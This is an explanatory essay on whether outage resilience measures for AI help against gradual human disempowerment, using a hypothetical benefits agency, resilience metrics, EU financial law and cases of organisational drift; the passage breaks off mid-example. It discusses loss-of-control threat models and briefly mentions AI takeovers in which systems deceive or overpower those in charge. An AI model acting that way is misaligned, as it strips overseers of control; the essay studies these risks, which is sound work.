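# Does Resilience Against AI Outages Protect Human Influence?

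## Outages and gradual disempowerment: two different problems

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human labour and decisions, without a sudden takeover. Human influence here means how much people's preferences affect what institutions and markets do. Outage-focused resilience, an older and more practical subject, covers the design and rules that keep a service running, or restore it quickly, when a component fails. Both subjects concern societies that hand a great deal of work to AI, but gradual disempowerment would happen while the AI systems keep working. Whether resilience measures designed for outages have any effect on it is an open question.

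A hypothetical benefits agency shows the difference. It pays housing and disability support, and an AI system reads the applications, checks them against tax and rent records, and decides who receives what.

Suppose the system goes down at nine on a Monday morning. Applicants see an error page, caseworkers cannot open their files, and by noon 4,000 claims are waiting and journalists are calling the press office. The system comes back on Tuesday, and staff clear the backlog by Friday. The agency pays the delayed claims and apologizes to the claimants.

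Now suppose instead that the system runs for ten years without a fault. It pays on time, makes fewer arithmetic errors than the caseworkers did and costs less. The agency stops replacing caseworkers who retire, and those who remain approve decisions in batches of several hundred. A second AI system hears the appeals. Ministers who want to change the rules choose among options drafted by the first system, because nobody at the agency could draft others. Claimants still vote and can still write letters, which get prompt, polite replies. By the tenth year, what claimants and caseworkers want no longer affects what the agency does, but none of the agency's performance indicators shows a problem.

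### Outages and the tools against them

An outage is a sudden, visible interruption of a service. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, went down at about the same time. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages at any one of them are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error that began at around 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time and applied a fix about half an hour later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause.

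The event left a clear record. Downdetector, a website where users report faults, received over 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The companies logged the trouble on their status pages, engineers knew what they had to repair, and the episode ended that day.

WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a run of failures in November 2026, including a worldwide breakdown of Microsoft's email and workplace software, a fault in the US Federal Aviation Administration's network that stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, payment delays at JPMorgan Chase, and interruptions at Apple and the National Security Agency. The US government said it had no evidence that the failures were connected. The companies and agencies mostly traced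 them to updates, maintenance and software bugs, so they are not examples of AI systems failing. AI does play an indirect part, because AI tools now uncover security holes that organisations then hurry to patch, and hurried patches can cause glitches.

Three kinds of tool recur in plans for such events: fallbacks, provider diversity and circuit breakers.

A fallback is a second way of running a service, and a machine fallback is a second automated system that takes over when the first fails. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (2026), a tianpan.co guide for software engineers, describes the usual arrangement for a firm whose product relies on another company's AI model. Requests go first to the preferred model. If it does not respond, they go to a cheaper model from the same company, then to a competitor's model, and perhaps, as a last resort, to an open-weight model (one anybody can download)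 on the firm's own machines. Software makes the switch in milliseconds, but the switch can go wrong. In Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026), Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, says that during the November disruptions some systems had to hand off to others, and the handoffs did not always come back as expected.

A human fallback consists of people who can run the service without AI and have practised doing so. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, offers a test for any institution: could it run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week? In the proposal, real fallback requires written triggers for when the AI must hand over control, operators who know who may switch it off, staff who have drilled the manual procedure, and managers who have watched them keep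 the plant or the ward within safe limits. A line in a risk register which assumes that staff will "switch to manual" is fake fallback. At the benefits agency, a binder of paper forms would also be fake fallback if no current employee had ever used the forms to decide a claim.

Provider diversity means using AI models or suppliers that are unlikely to fail together. If two suppliers are each down 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 per cent of the time, which cuts the time without service from 88 hours a year to less than one. This gain depends on the failures being independent. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several suppliers, still had problems on 3 September, and International Business Times Australia reports that the company attributed them to simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude.

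A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits an automated process when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. In the software that tianpan.co describes, the breaker trips after a few failed requests and stops sending traffic to the faulty model. After a wait, it sends a trial request to see whether the model has recovered. Circuit breakers can also use measures that aren't technical. If the benefits agency normally refuses a quarter of all claims, for example, it could freeze automatic refusals on any day when the share passes 40 per cent, until a person has looked into the reason.

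Each of these tools needs a signal before it can act. A fallback starts when a person or monitoring program detects a failure, and a breaker trips when a measurement crosses a set limit. This makes silent degradation, a fault engineers already know, hard to handle. The model answers at its normal speed but its answers become slightly worse, so ordinary monitors detect nothing and only regular checks of answer quality will find the problem.

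### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The ten-year story about the benefits agency illustrates, on a small scale, an argument that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made about whole societies in *Position*. The paper first circulated in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it later that year. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with abrupt takeovers, in which AI systems deceive or overpower the people in charge of them. Kulveit and colleagues instead assume that AI improves steadily and that AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain power. They argue that people could still lose control of their civilisation.

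Their subject is what they call societal systems, such as economies, states and cultures. They describe such a system as aligned when it tends to produce what people want. The argument has six claims:

1. Societal systems respond to human action and in turn shape everybody's future. At present they serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them aligned: explicit human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
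3. If AI reduces that reliance, people become less able to align the systems by either route, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially all together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

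The second claim needs the most explanation because half of it, implicit alignment, is easy to overlook. Explicit alignment is familiar. Voters remove a government, customers stop using a shop, and claimants appeal against a decision. Implicit alignment arises without anyone intending it. A state that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and a ministry needs clerks who will carry out its orders. Before the AI system arrived at the benefits agency, several hundred caseworkers would have had to apply a cruel new rule. Some would have applied it leniently, and others would have complained to their managers, resigned or contacted a newspaper. The agency employed them because it could not process claims without them, not as a safeguard, but depending on them also restrained it. Kulveit and colleagues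 remark that people find it hard to recognise how important this mechanism is because they have never seen it absent.

The third claim connects the two forms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would go on protecting people after their labour had ceased to matter, and their example is public finance. A state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and little from its citizens' work, has little incentive to ensure that those citizens are well represented. Citizens can still vote, but governments have lost part of their reason to take those votes seriously. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this step. If explicit alignment could work on its own, the displacement of human labour would cause economic upheaval, possibly severe, but people would not lose influence as a result.

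*Position* argues that people would let this happen because of competition. Firms, ministries and individuals find that AI does a task better or more cheaply, and those who hold back lose ground to those who adopt it. No single decision to delegate (hand a task or decision to an AI system) need be foolish or ill-intentioned. The fifth claim explains why pressure from one sphere may defeat resistance in another. If a government tried to protect human jobs by law, companies that profit from replacing people would have a motive to lobby against the law and sway public opinion, and success would bring them more profit to spend on both. AI might also give states more power over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against the trend.

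Gradual disempowerment may begin before AI fully replaces people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, deals mainly with a related but separate phenomenon it calls situational disempowerment, which concerns individual users in their exchanges with an AI assistant rather than people's influence on society at large. But the study connects the two. Before people compete with autonomous AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people who work alone, and their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still hold every job.

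None of the six claims requires a system to break down, which sets the argument apart from every case in the previous part. Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies, states and cultures have had to look after people because they needed people's participation to thrive. If that need disappears, these systems may keep functioning and growing without the same reason to ensure that people flourish. Factories could still produce goods, the treasury could still collect revenue, and the benefits agency could still pay out.

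This scenario is disputed. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports disagreement about how serious the problem is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence.

### Degrees of disempowerment

People can lose influence and remain well off. Suppose that over some decades an economy grows tenfold while people's combined income doubles. People can buy more than before, but their share of all income has fallen by four-fifths. If spending follows income, producers have correspondingly less reason to attend to what people want. This is relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. In the same economy,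 competition for land and energy might raise prices until ordinary households could not afford food or heating. Kulveit and colleagues' sixth claim extends to this extreme, where people might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to notice because the usual measures of welfare would all be rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or ruin human civilisation, includes a scenario in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. The paper represents effective human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). This number is conceptual shorthand, not something any instrument measures, and it hides how influence is spread among people. A society in which a hundred executives steer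 everything might receive the same score as one in which eight million citizens share control.

A low score describes people's influence at one moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence. Formal authority could survive all this, with the minister at the benefits agency still signing the regulations.

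The same analysis distinguishes dependence from disempowerment. A user is dependent on AI when stopping its use would do more harm than the user can bear. A patient with a pacemaker depends on it entirely and has no less say in how she lives. The benefits agency would become dependent on its AI system once it could no longer pay claimants without the system, perhaps in the fourth or fifth year, but a determined legislature might still dictate what the system pays and to whom. The story was written so that delegation, dependence and loss of influence came in sequence, but a real institution might stop at any point along the way.

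Gradual disempowerment is also harder to detect than an outage. OpenAI's users discovered within minutes that ChatGPT was down, but nobody at the benefits agency could name the day its claimants stopped mattering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that when armed forces hand decisions to AI, small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority.

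### Three possible answers

What, then, do fallbacks, provider diversity and circuit breakers do about gradual disempowerment? There are three candidate answers.

One view is that preparing for outages also helps protect human influence. The paper *proving human fallback before ai runs the system* takes this view, with chemical plants as its main example. It warns that operators who supervise reliable automation for years may lose both the skill to run the plant and the confidence to overrule the AI, even though the manuals still describe them as in control. It proposes regular drills without AI to maintain the skill. After a shutdown, the AI would at first only advise while staff ran the unit by hand, and managers would check whether staff could still correctly disagree with it. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" for this loss of authority and competence inside an organisation, whereas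 Kulveit and colleagues use it more broadly for the loss of human influence over economies and states. On this view the two losses are connected, because a society whose members can still do the work is able to refuse to leave it to machines.

Another possibility is that the tools have no effect on human influence. They respond to failures, and nothing fails in the ten-year story. The standby model would never have started, the breaker would never have tripped, and the claimants would have lost influence in the same way even if the agency had bought the best resilience tools on the market. On this view, the tools are worth having because they keep payments on time, but protecting human influence requires something else, such as Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for measuring human influence and limiting that of AI.

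The remaining answer is that the tools make things worse, because they make dependence on AI safer and so encourage more of it. Some of the reasoning can start from Jackson (2026), *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Jackson expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of economic life. The value of AI to a firm or a country will then be its benefits minus the losses from accidents. Resilience reduces those losses, so it becomes a source of competitive advantage comparable to policies that promote AI adoption. If the benefits agency's AI system saves 10 million a year and outages cost it 4 million, the net gain is 6 million. Fallbacks that cost 1 million and cut the damage from outages to 1 million would raise the net gain to 8 million. Jackson counts this kind of gain as a good result and doesn't discuss lost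 influence. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would see that the larger gain also strengthens the case for giving the AI system the next department.

More than one of these answers can be true, because fallbacks differ and so do the conditions in which institutions use them: whether staff actually practise, how much the agency has already delegated, and whether anyone outside it can still force a change. One fallback is a rota under which caseworkers decide claims themselves for one week every quarter. Another is a contract for a standby model in another data centre. Both would have got the agency through the Monday outage, but there is no reason to assume they would have had the same effect over the ten years.

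## What resilience preserves: a working service or human influence

One view is that outage tools have no bearing on disempowerment because they protect a service, not anyone's influence over what the service does. On this view, a standby AI model is like a hospital's emergency generator, which keeps the power on but doesn't protect patients' say in who runs the hospital.

The argument rests on two claims, that a good resilience score is no evidence about human influence and that the tools that produce the score do not change that influence. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a tool bought for one purpose often has side effects.

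### Scoring resilience by lost service

A widely used way to score resilience comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a community's infrastructure comes through an earthquake. They wrote Q(t) for the quality of the infrastructure at time t, as a percentage of its full level. If the earthquake strikes at time t₀ and recovery is complete at t₁, the loss of resilience is

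R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

On a graph, R is the area between the line of full service and the line of actual service. If a water network's service drops to 50 per cent and recovers steadily over ten days, R is 50 × 10 ÷ 2 = 250 percentage-point-days. Engineers can reduce R by making the drop smaller or the recovery faster.

In a five-year version of the benefits agency example, the computer platform fails once a month. Caseworkers and the AI system both use it, so all work stops until engineers restore it exactly one hour later. Each outage causes a loss of 100 point-hours, which adds up to 1,200 point-hours every year. Over the five years, the share of cases that staff decide falls from 80 per cent to 5 per cent. If the agency handles 200,000 cases a year, its caseworkers decide 160,000 in the first year and 10,000 in the fifth, but the resilience score is the same in both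 years.

The result depends partly on the kind of outage. If failures stopped only the AI system and caseworkers carried on, the agency would lose 20 points of service in an hour's failure in the first year and 95 in the fifth. That almost fivefold worsening in the score would be at least some evidence that the agency had become more dependent on the AI. But a standby model that cut each interruption to under thirteen minutes would return the score to its first-year level and remove that evidence.

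Q in the formula does not have to be a level of service. Suppose an analyst instead uses the share of cases decided by staff, with the original 80 per cent as the norm. If that share falls by equal steps each year, the shortfall adds up to 187.5 point-years, while all sixty outages together come to about 0.7. The handover, which did not show up when Q measured service, is now more than 250 times as large as the outages.

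This substitution creates several problems. Unlike an earthquake, a handover that nobody intends to reverse has no recovery date t₁, so the calculated loss keeps growing for as long as the analyst keeps counting. Somebody also has to defend 80 per cent as the right norm, because almost all of the loss vanishes if managers reset the norm to the current share every January. The share of cases decided by staff is also a poor measure of influence, since a caseworker who approves several hundred decisions at a time still counts as deciding them. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) warns that many attempts to measure resilience have little relationship to it, and that relying on a few measurements can block deeper understanding.

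The measurement claim therefore holds for the usual score, but the causal claim does not follow from it. An agency that relied on a standby model and one whose staff took turns doing the work manually each quarter could have equal scores after five years, but only the second would still employ people who knew how to decide an applicant's claim.

### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

Ecologists faced a similar difficulty decades earlier. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) distinguishes two properties that share a name. Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance and the speed at which it returns to its steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before different variables and processes control its behaviour. For a ball in a bowl, engineering resilience describes how fast the ball rolls back after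 a push, and ecological resilience describes how hard a push it can take before it rolls over the rim into another bowl.

Holling observed that a grassland's engineering resilience might be high while its ecological resilience was falling. In eastern and southern Africa, herds of wild animals used to graze the land intensely and then move on, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, which gave the productive grasses a constant advantage. Output rose, but the drought-resistant grasses dwindled. A drought that the old grassland would have survived could now let woody shrubs take over.

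He accepted that tight control does not always end badly, and gave body temperature as an example. Cold-blooded land animals can survive internal temperatures across a range of about 40 degrees Celsius, cold-blooded water animals across about 30, and birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely, across about 20. Birds and mammals have flourished despite this narrower range, so some systems can do well even though they tolerate a smaller range of shocks.

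The benefits agency has excellent engineering resilience, because it is back within the hour. Its ecological resilience is harder to judge, because control over decisions has passed from caseworkers to a model. An observer who thinks caseworkers should keep making the decisions will conclude that the agency has changed into something else, while one who cares only that claimants get paid will conclude that nothing has changed. Holling's definition doesn't determine which of them has chosen the right state to preserve.

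In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) made that choice explicit by arguing that anyone who assesses resilience must first specify "of what to what", meaning which configuration of the system and which disturbances. One of their examples is a lake that can be clear or murky. Rain carries phosphorus from farmland into the lake, where much of it settles in the sediment. When the sediment holds little phosphorus, the lake becomes clear again after any pulse of pollution. When it holds a moderate amount, the lake recovers only if the pulse is small enough, and the largest pulse it can recover from is a measure of the clear state's resilience. When it holds a lot, the water turns murky whatever its starting point, and the clear state has no resilience. Undesirable states, such as murky water or a dictatorship, can also be resilient, so high resilience is not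 always good.

Carpenter and colleagues added that a society can gain resilience in one period at the expense of the next. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies to persist, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Eventually, they cleared so much forest that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil.

For the benefits agency, the usual score measures how well payments withstand platform failures over a few hours. Someone worried about disempowerment would want to know how well claimants' ability to overturn a rule would withstand ten years of pressure to cut costs. The agency could have high resilience in one of these respects and none in the other.

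A working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) is broader than recovery from outages, because it covers continuous stress as well as sudden disruption. But it describes a resilient system as one that continues to "perform as required" without specifying who sets the requirements. At the agency, the ministry sets them, and claimants might have different ones.

Tauchnitz (2026), a researcher in social ethics at the University of Lucerne, distinguishes adaptive resilience, the capacity to cope and keep functioning, from agency-based resilience, the capacity to judge, contest and change the conditions one is coping with. She fears that AI could increase the first while eroding the second, partly because frustration drives people to demand change and smooth services remove frustration. Agustin (2026), of the Responsible Innovation Lab, describes public services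 that stay online while officials become handlers of exceptions, with little say over how the system is designed or how its success is measured. He considers mistaking continuity for resilience a greater danger than disruption. Both wrote short essays for a collection on resilience and AI, and neither offers measurements. Their distinction is still useful because it explains how two people could disagree about whether the same agency is resilient.

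Broadening the definition of resilience to include human influence would change only what people ought to measure, and the agency's standby model would work exactly as before. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) defines resilience as the capacity to absorb disruption while preserving both effective action and human agency. On that definition, an organisation whose staff could no longer challenge the AI system would not be resilient, however quickly it recovered from outages. Liu and colleagues also report an experiment in which people using ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40 per cent faster, which they count as successful use of a tool, not as evidence of resilience.

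### A test on European financial law

Laws make the choice between these meanings concrete by specifying what institutions must report. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union manage their information and communication technology. Firms must report major incidents to their supervisors, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria for which incidents count as major.

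An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may result in data losses or passes at least two of the other thresholds. At a hypothetical bank, loan officers decide 80 per cent of loan applications at the start of a five-year period and 5 per cent at the end. An AI system decides the rest, and during those five years nobody hacks it and it never stops running.

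| Criterion | Main thresholds | Would the handover pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 10% of daily transactions by number or value | Only if applicants count as "adversely impacted", because all of them can still use the service |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, probable failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a damaging loss of clients | Yes, on a literal reading, if a newspaper covers it |
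| Duration and downtime | More than 24 hours until resolution, or more than 2 hours of downtime in technology that supports critical functions | No downtime, and no fault to resolve |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states | Yes, if the bank lends in two countries |
| Data losses | Harm to data that damages the firm's objectives or compliance, or a malicious intrusion that may cause data losses | No |
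| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 | Possibly, if the costs of moving staff count |

The bank's handover is not an incident under DORA, which defines an incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. The bank planned the handover, and its systems are secure. DORA's thresholds therefore do not apply, even though a determined reader could find two that the handover passes, such as media coverage and an impact in two countries.

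A rule on recurring incidents comes closer to dealing with slow change. Small incidents count together as a major one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. A monitor of gradual change would also need to add up events that look minor individually. But the rule covers only incidents, and a month in which loan officers decide slightly fewer applications does not count as an incident.

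When a bank calculates the cost of an incident, it includes the cost of recovering staff's lost or impaired skills but excludes the cost of keeping skills up to date, which it treats as an ordinary business expense. If loan officers forget how to assess an application, the bank counts that loss only after something else has gone wrong and it has to pay to retrain them.

DORA's reports help supervisors oversee firms and stop trouble spreading through the financial system. The reporting rules also cover more than interruptions, since the Commission made malicious intrusions into critical systems reportable even when their effects are not yet known. This shows that legislators can write a rule about harm that customers cannot see. But these reporting rules have no equivalent for the transfer of decisions from people to AI.

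### The duty to plan an exit

DORA goes further by requiring a financial firm to have an exit strategy when a technology supplier supports a critical or important function. *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, a guide to the Act from the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists the supplier's possible failure and a decline in its service among the risks to plan for. The firm must be able to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. This duty applies even while everything is working. It treats being unable to leave as a risk in itself, which is close to treating dependence as a risk.

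Meeting the duty on paper is easier than being able to leave a service. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance vendor, that a bank can have every contractual right to terminate a service and still be unable to do so in practice. Copla has a commercial interest in saying this, but the bank's case makes it plausible. If the bank has kept 20 loan officers and would need 300 to decide every application, it could not add the other 280 during a six-month notice period.

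Even a strategy that works may not give those loan officers more influence. The bank can comply by switching from one company's credit model to another's over a weekend. This shows that it can do without a particular supplier, but its loan officers still decide 5 per cent of applications. An "in-house" replacement could also be a model running on the bank's own machines rather than people.

The provision that comes closest to protecting human influence requires that a firm be able to end a contract when the contract, or circumstances connected with it, prevent its supervisor from supervising it effectively. If a supplier refuses to let the supervisor examine how its model rejects applicants, the bank has a legal ground to leave even if the service works perfectly. This protects a public authority's power over the bank and, indirectly, the influence voters have through that authority. The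 protection is narrow because it covers arrangements with outside suppliers, not the bank's decision to let AI decide.

### The reply from resilience engineering

Resilience researchers may object that this argument oversimplifies resilience. In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the founders of resilience engineering, sorted the uses of the word into four concepts: rebound, a return to equilibrium after a disruption; robustness; graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds what the system was built for; and sustained adaptability, a network's ability to keep adapting as conditions change. These can conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make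 rebound harder.

Bruneau's integral captures rebound and robustness, and outage tools mostly serve the same two concepts. Resilience engineering as Woods practises it is mainly about two others, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability, which are left out when resilience is equated with quick recovery.

The omitted half would make a difference at the benefits agency. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) proposes measuring how much of a system's room for manoeuvre current work has already used up, and comparing the remainder with what new events may require. The agency receives about 800 cases per working day. Suppose a court forbids it to let any AI model decide disability claims, which make up half of those cases. The standby model can't help, because the ruling covers it too. If the ruling came in the first year, when caseworkers decide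 640 cases a day, they could shift their effort to the 400 disability claims. By the fifth year they decide 40 cases a day and could perhaps manage 60 with overtime. Every outage in those five years lasted an hour, yet the agency has lost most of its ability to cope with such a ruling. A resilience engineer could have measured the decline in the second year.

*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) argues that plans and automation always have gaps, and that organisations survive because staff notice trouble and improvise, which Woods calls a fundamentally human capability. Skilled improvisation looks effortless from outside, so managers underestimate it and may cut the resources it relies on. Pressure to follow rules and plans exactly also weakens it, because staff who fear punishment stop using their initiative. Woods draws on case studies of emergency departments, space mission control and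 the engineers who keep large websites running.

The initiative that lets a caseworker rescue a claim that fits no category is much the same freedom that lets her apply a cruel rule leniently or object to it. An agency that preserved her initiative for the sake of resilience might therefore also preserve some human influence, which is the most serious difficulty for the irrelevance argument.

The overlap is only partial. Woods's view that people are essential depends on what automation can do, so it could become false. If AI systems handled surprises better than caseworkers, the agency could increase its adaptive capacity while removing people. The discipline's definitions also take the organisation's goals as given. *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience* (Herrera, 2016) defines adaptive capacity as the ability to adjust activities and resources to regulate processes "relative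 to targets and constraints". Highly adaptable caseworkers could keep the agency running through a court ruling, a cyberattack and a flood of new claims, and each time restore a rule that most claimants oppose. They would restrain the ministry only if it needed their cooperation and they were free to withhold it.

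## Slow change that alarms do not register

Circuit breakers, automatic fallbacks and DORA's incident reports are all triggered when something crosses a threshold, which engineers often set relative to recent behaviour. They have good reason to. A benefits agency gets more claims every winter, and more each year as the population ages, so an alarm based on figures from five years ago would go off constantly. But if the baseline moves with the data, the alarm can miss a change of any size if it happens slowly enough.

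### A baseline that moves

Suppose the benefits agency wants a warning if it is handing decisions to its AI system too quickly. The system has decided 10 per cent of claims for some time, but the share then starts to rise by 1.5 percentage points a month. The agency sets an alarm to go off whenever the share is more than 5 points above its average over the previous three months.

| Month | Share decided by AI | Average of previous three months | Gap from that average | Gap from the original 10% |
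|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 10% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 13% | 10.5% | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 14.5% | 11.5% | 3 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 16% | 13% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 30 | 55% | 52% | 3 points | 45 points |
| 60 | 100% | 97% | 3 points | 90 points |

The alarm never goes off, because the average trails the current figure by two months and the gap stays at 3 points even in month 60, when the AI system decides every claim. If the same 5-point threshold were measured from the original 10 per cent, the alarm would go off in month 4.

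Averaging over more months lets an alarm catch slower rises, but not all of them. The average of the previous k months trails the current figure by (k + 1) ÷ 2 months, so an alarm with a threshold of T points misses any steady rise of up to 2T ÷ (k + 1) points a month. This limit is 2.5 points a month for the agency's alarm. With a twelve-month average, it drops to about 0.77 points, and the alarm would catch the agency's rise. It would still miss a rise of 0.75 points a month, which takes the share from 10 to 100 per cent in ten years.

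The same three-month alarm reacts strongly to a sudden change. If half the caseworkers caught flu and the share jumped from 10 to 16 per cent in a month, the alarm would go off at once. If the share was still 16 per cent a month later, the three-month average would have risen to 12 per cent and the alarm would stop.

A fixed baseline lets the alarm detect slow change, but somebody still has to act on the alarm. If managers respond each time by making the AI system's current share of claims the new baseline, the alarm goes off every four months, fifteen times in all, and the AI system still decides every claim by month 60.

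### Creeping crises

Governments have similar difficulty with slow threats. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call such a threat a creeping crisis and define it by five elements. It endangers widely shared values or life-sustaining systems, develops over time and across places, and is foreshadowed by smaller events. Political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities deal with it only partly or inadequately.

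Organised crime in the Netherlands is one of their cases. For years, experts warned that Dutch criminals had a major role in the world trade in chemical drugs and that their money threatened the integrity of public institutions. Gang violence grew worse, with public executions, a beheading and the deaths of bystanders, but politicians did not make the problem a priority. On 18 September 2019, an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day, politicians professed shock and called for a comprehensive response.

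If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment has at least the first two elements, since it threatens people's say over their own societies and spreads from one institution to another. It is less clear what its precursor events would be. The Dutch public could recognise a killing as a sign of something worse, but the benefits agency's decision not to replace a retiring employee looks like ordinary budgeting.

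Boin and colleagues suggest several reasons why a society might fail to act, and three apply directly to the agency. First, officials may overlook what they do not measure. Second, no one is responsible for the problem, because risk managers handle agreed risks, crisis managers handle emergencies, and a creeping crisis is neither. Third, people may recognise a threat but tolerate it because they rely on whatever produces it, as they do with cheap antibiotics or big data. By the time the agency's managers worry about delegation, they may have no other way to pay claimants.

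Boin and colleagues also observe that if officials treat a symptom effectively, attention to the underlying threat may fade. Outage tools could have this effect. A two-day outage might lead a minister to ask why nobody at the agency can decide a claim by hand, but if a standby model takes over within seconds, the minister has no reason to ask. The tool would then have removed one of the public's few chances to see how much the agency had delegated. This is an inference from a conceptual paper that proposes research questions without testing them, so how often it happens is unknown.

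Their own remedy also works poorly against slow change. They compare institutions to immune cells, which search the body for things that do not belong there, and recommend that governments start by detecting anomalies. But no month in the agency's figures is an anomaly, because each is almost the same as the month before.

### How organisations drift towards danger

Safety researchers have studied how people inside an organisation approach danger without deciding to. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

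Instructions never settle every detail, so staff constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers favour whatever saves money, and staff favour whatever saves effort. These steady pressures push the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up.

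People often can't tell how close they are to the boundary. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so nothing visible happens when one fails. Whether one person's shortcut is safe may also depend on shortcuts others take elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking had each tried to cut costs, and none of them could see the combined effect. He argues that if a safety measure had removed the final trigger in such a case, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

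In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. She called it the normalisation of deviance. People notice that equipment is not behaving as designed, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to regard the behaviour as acceptable. This is also a moving baseline, but in people's judgement. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, points out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but organisational, political and economic conditions obscured it.

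Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the idea to organisations that move slowly towards danger without anyone having to break a rule. They drift through small steps that each look normal and reasonable. Organisations take these steps when money is short and competitors are close, and each step differs only slightly from the last, which went well. Regulators can contribute to the drift by approving the steps. One of Dekker's main cases is the crash of an Alaska Airlines flight.

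### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. Pilots keep an MD-83 level partly by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A motor turns a long steel screw inside a bronze nut to raise or lower the front of the stabiliser. The nut's threads wear slowly if mechanics keep the assembly greased, but on Flight 261 they had worn so thin that they sheared off.

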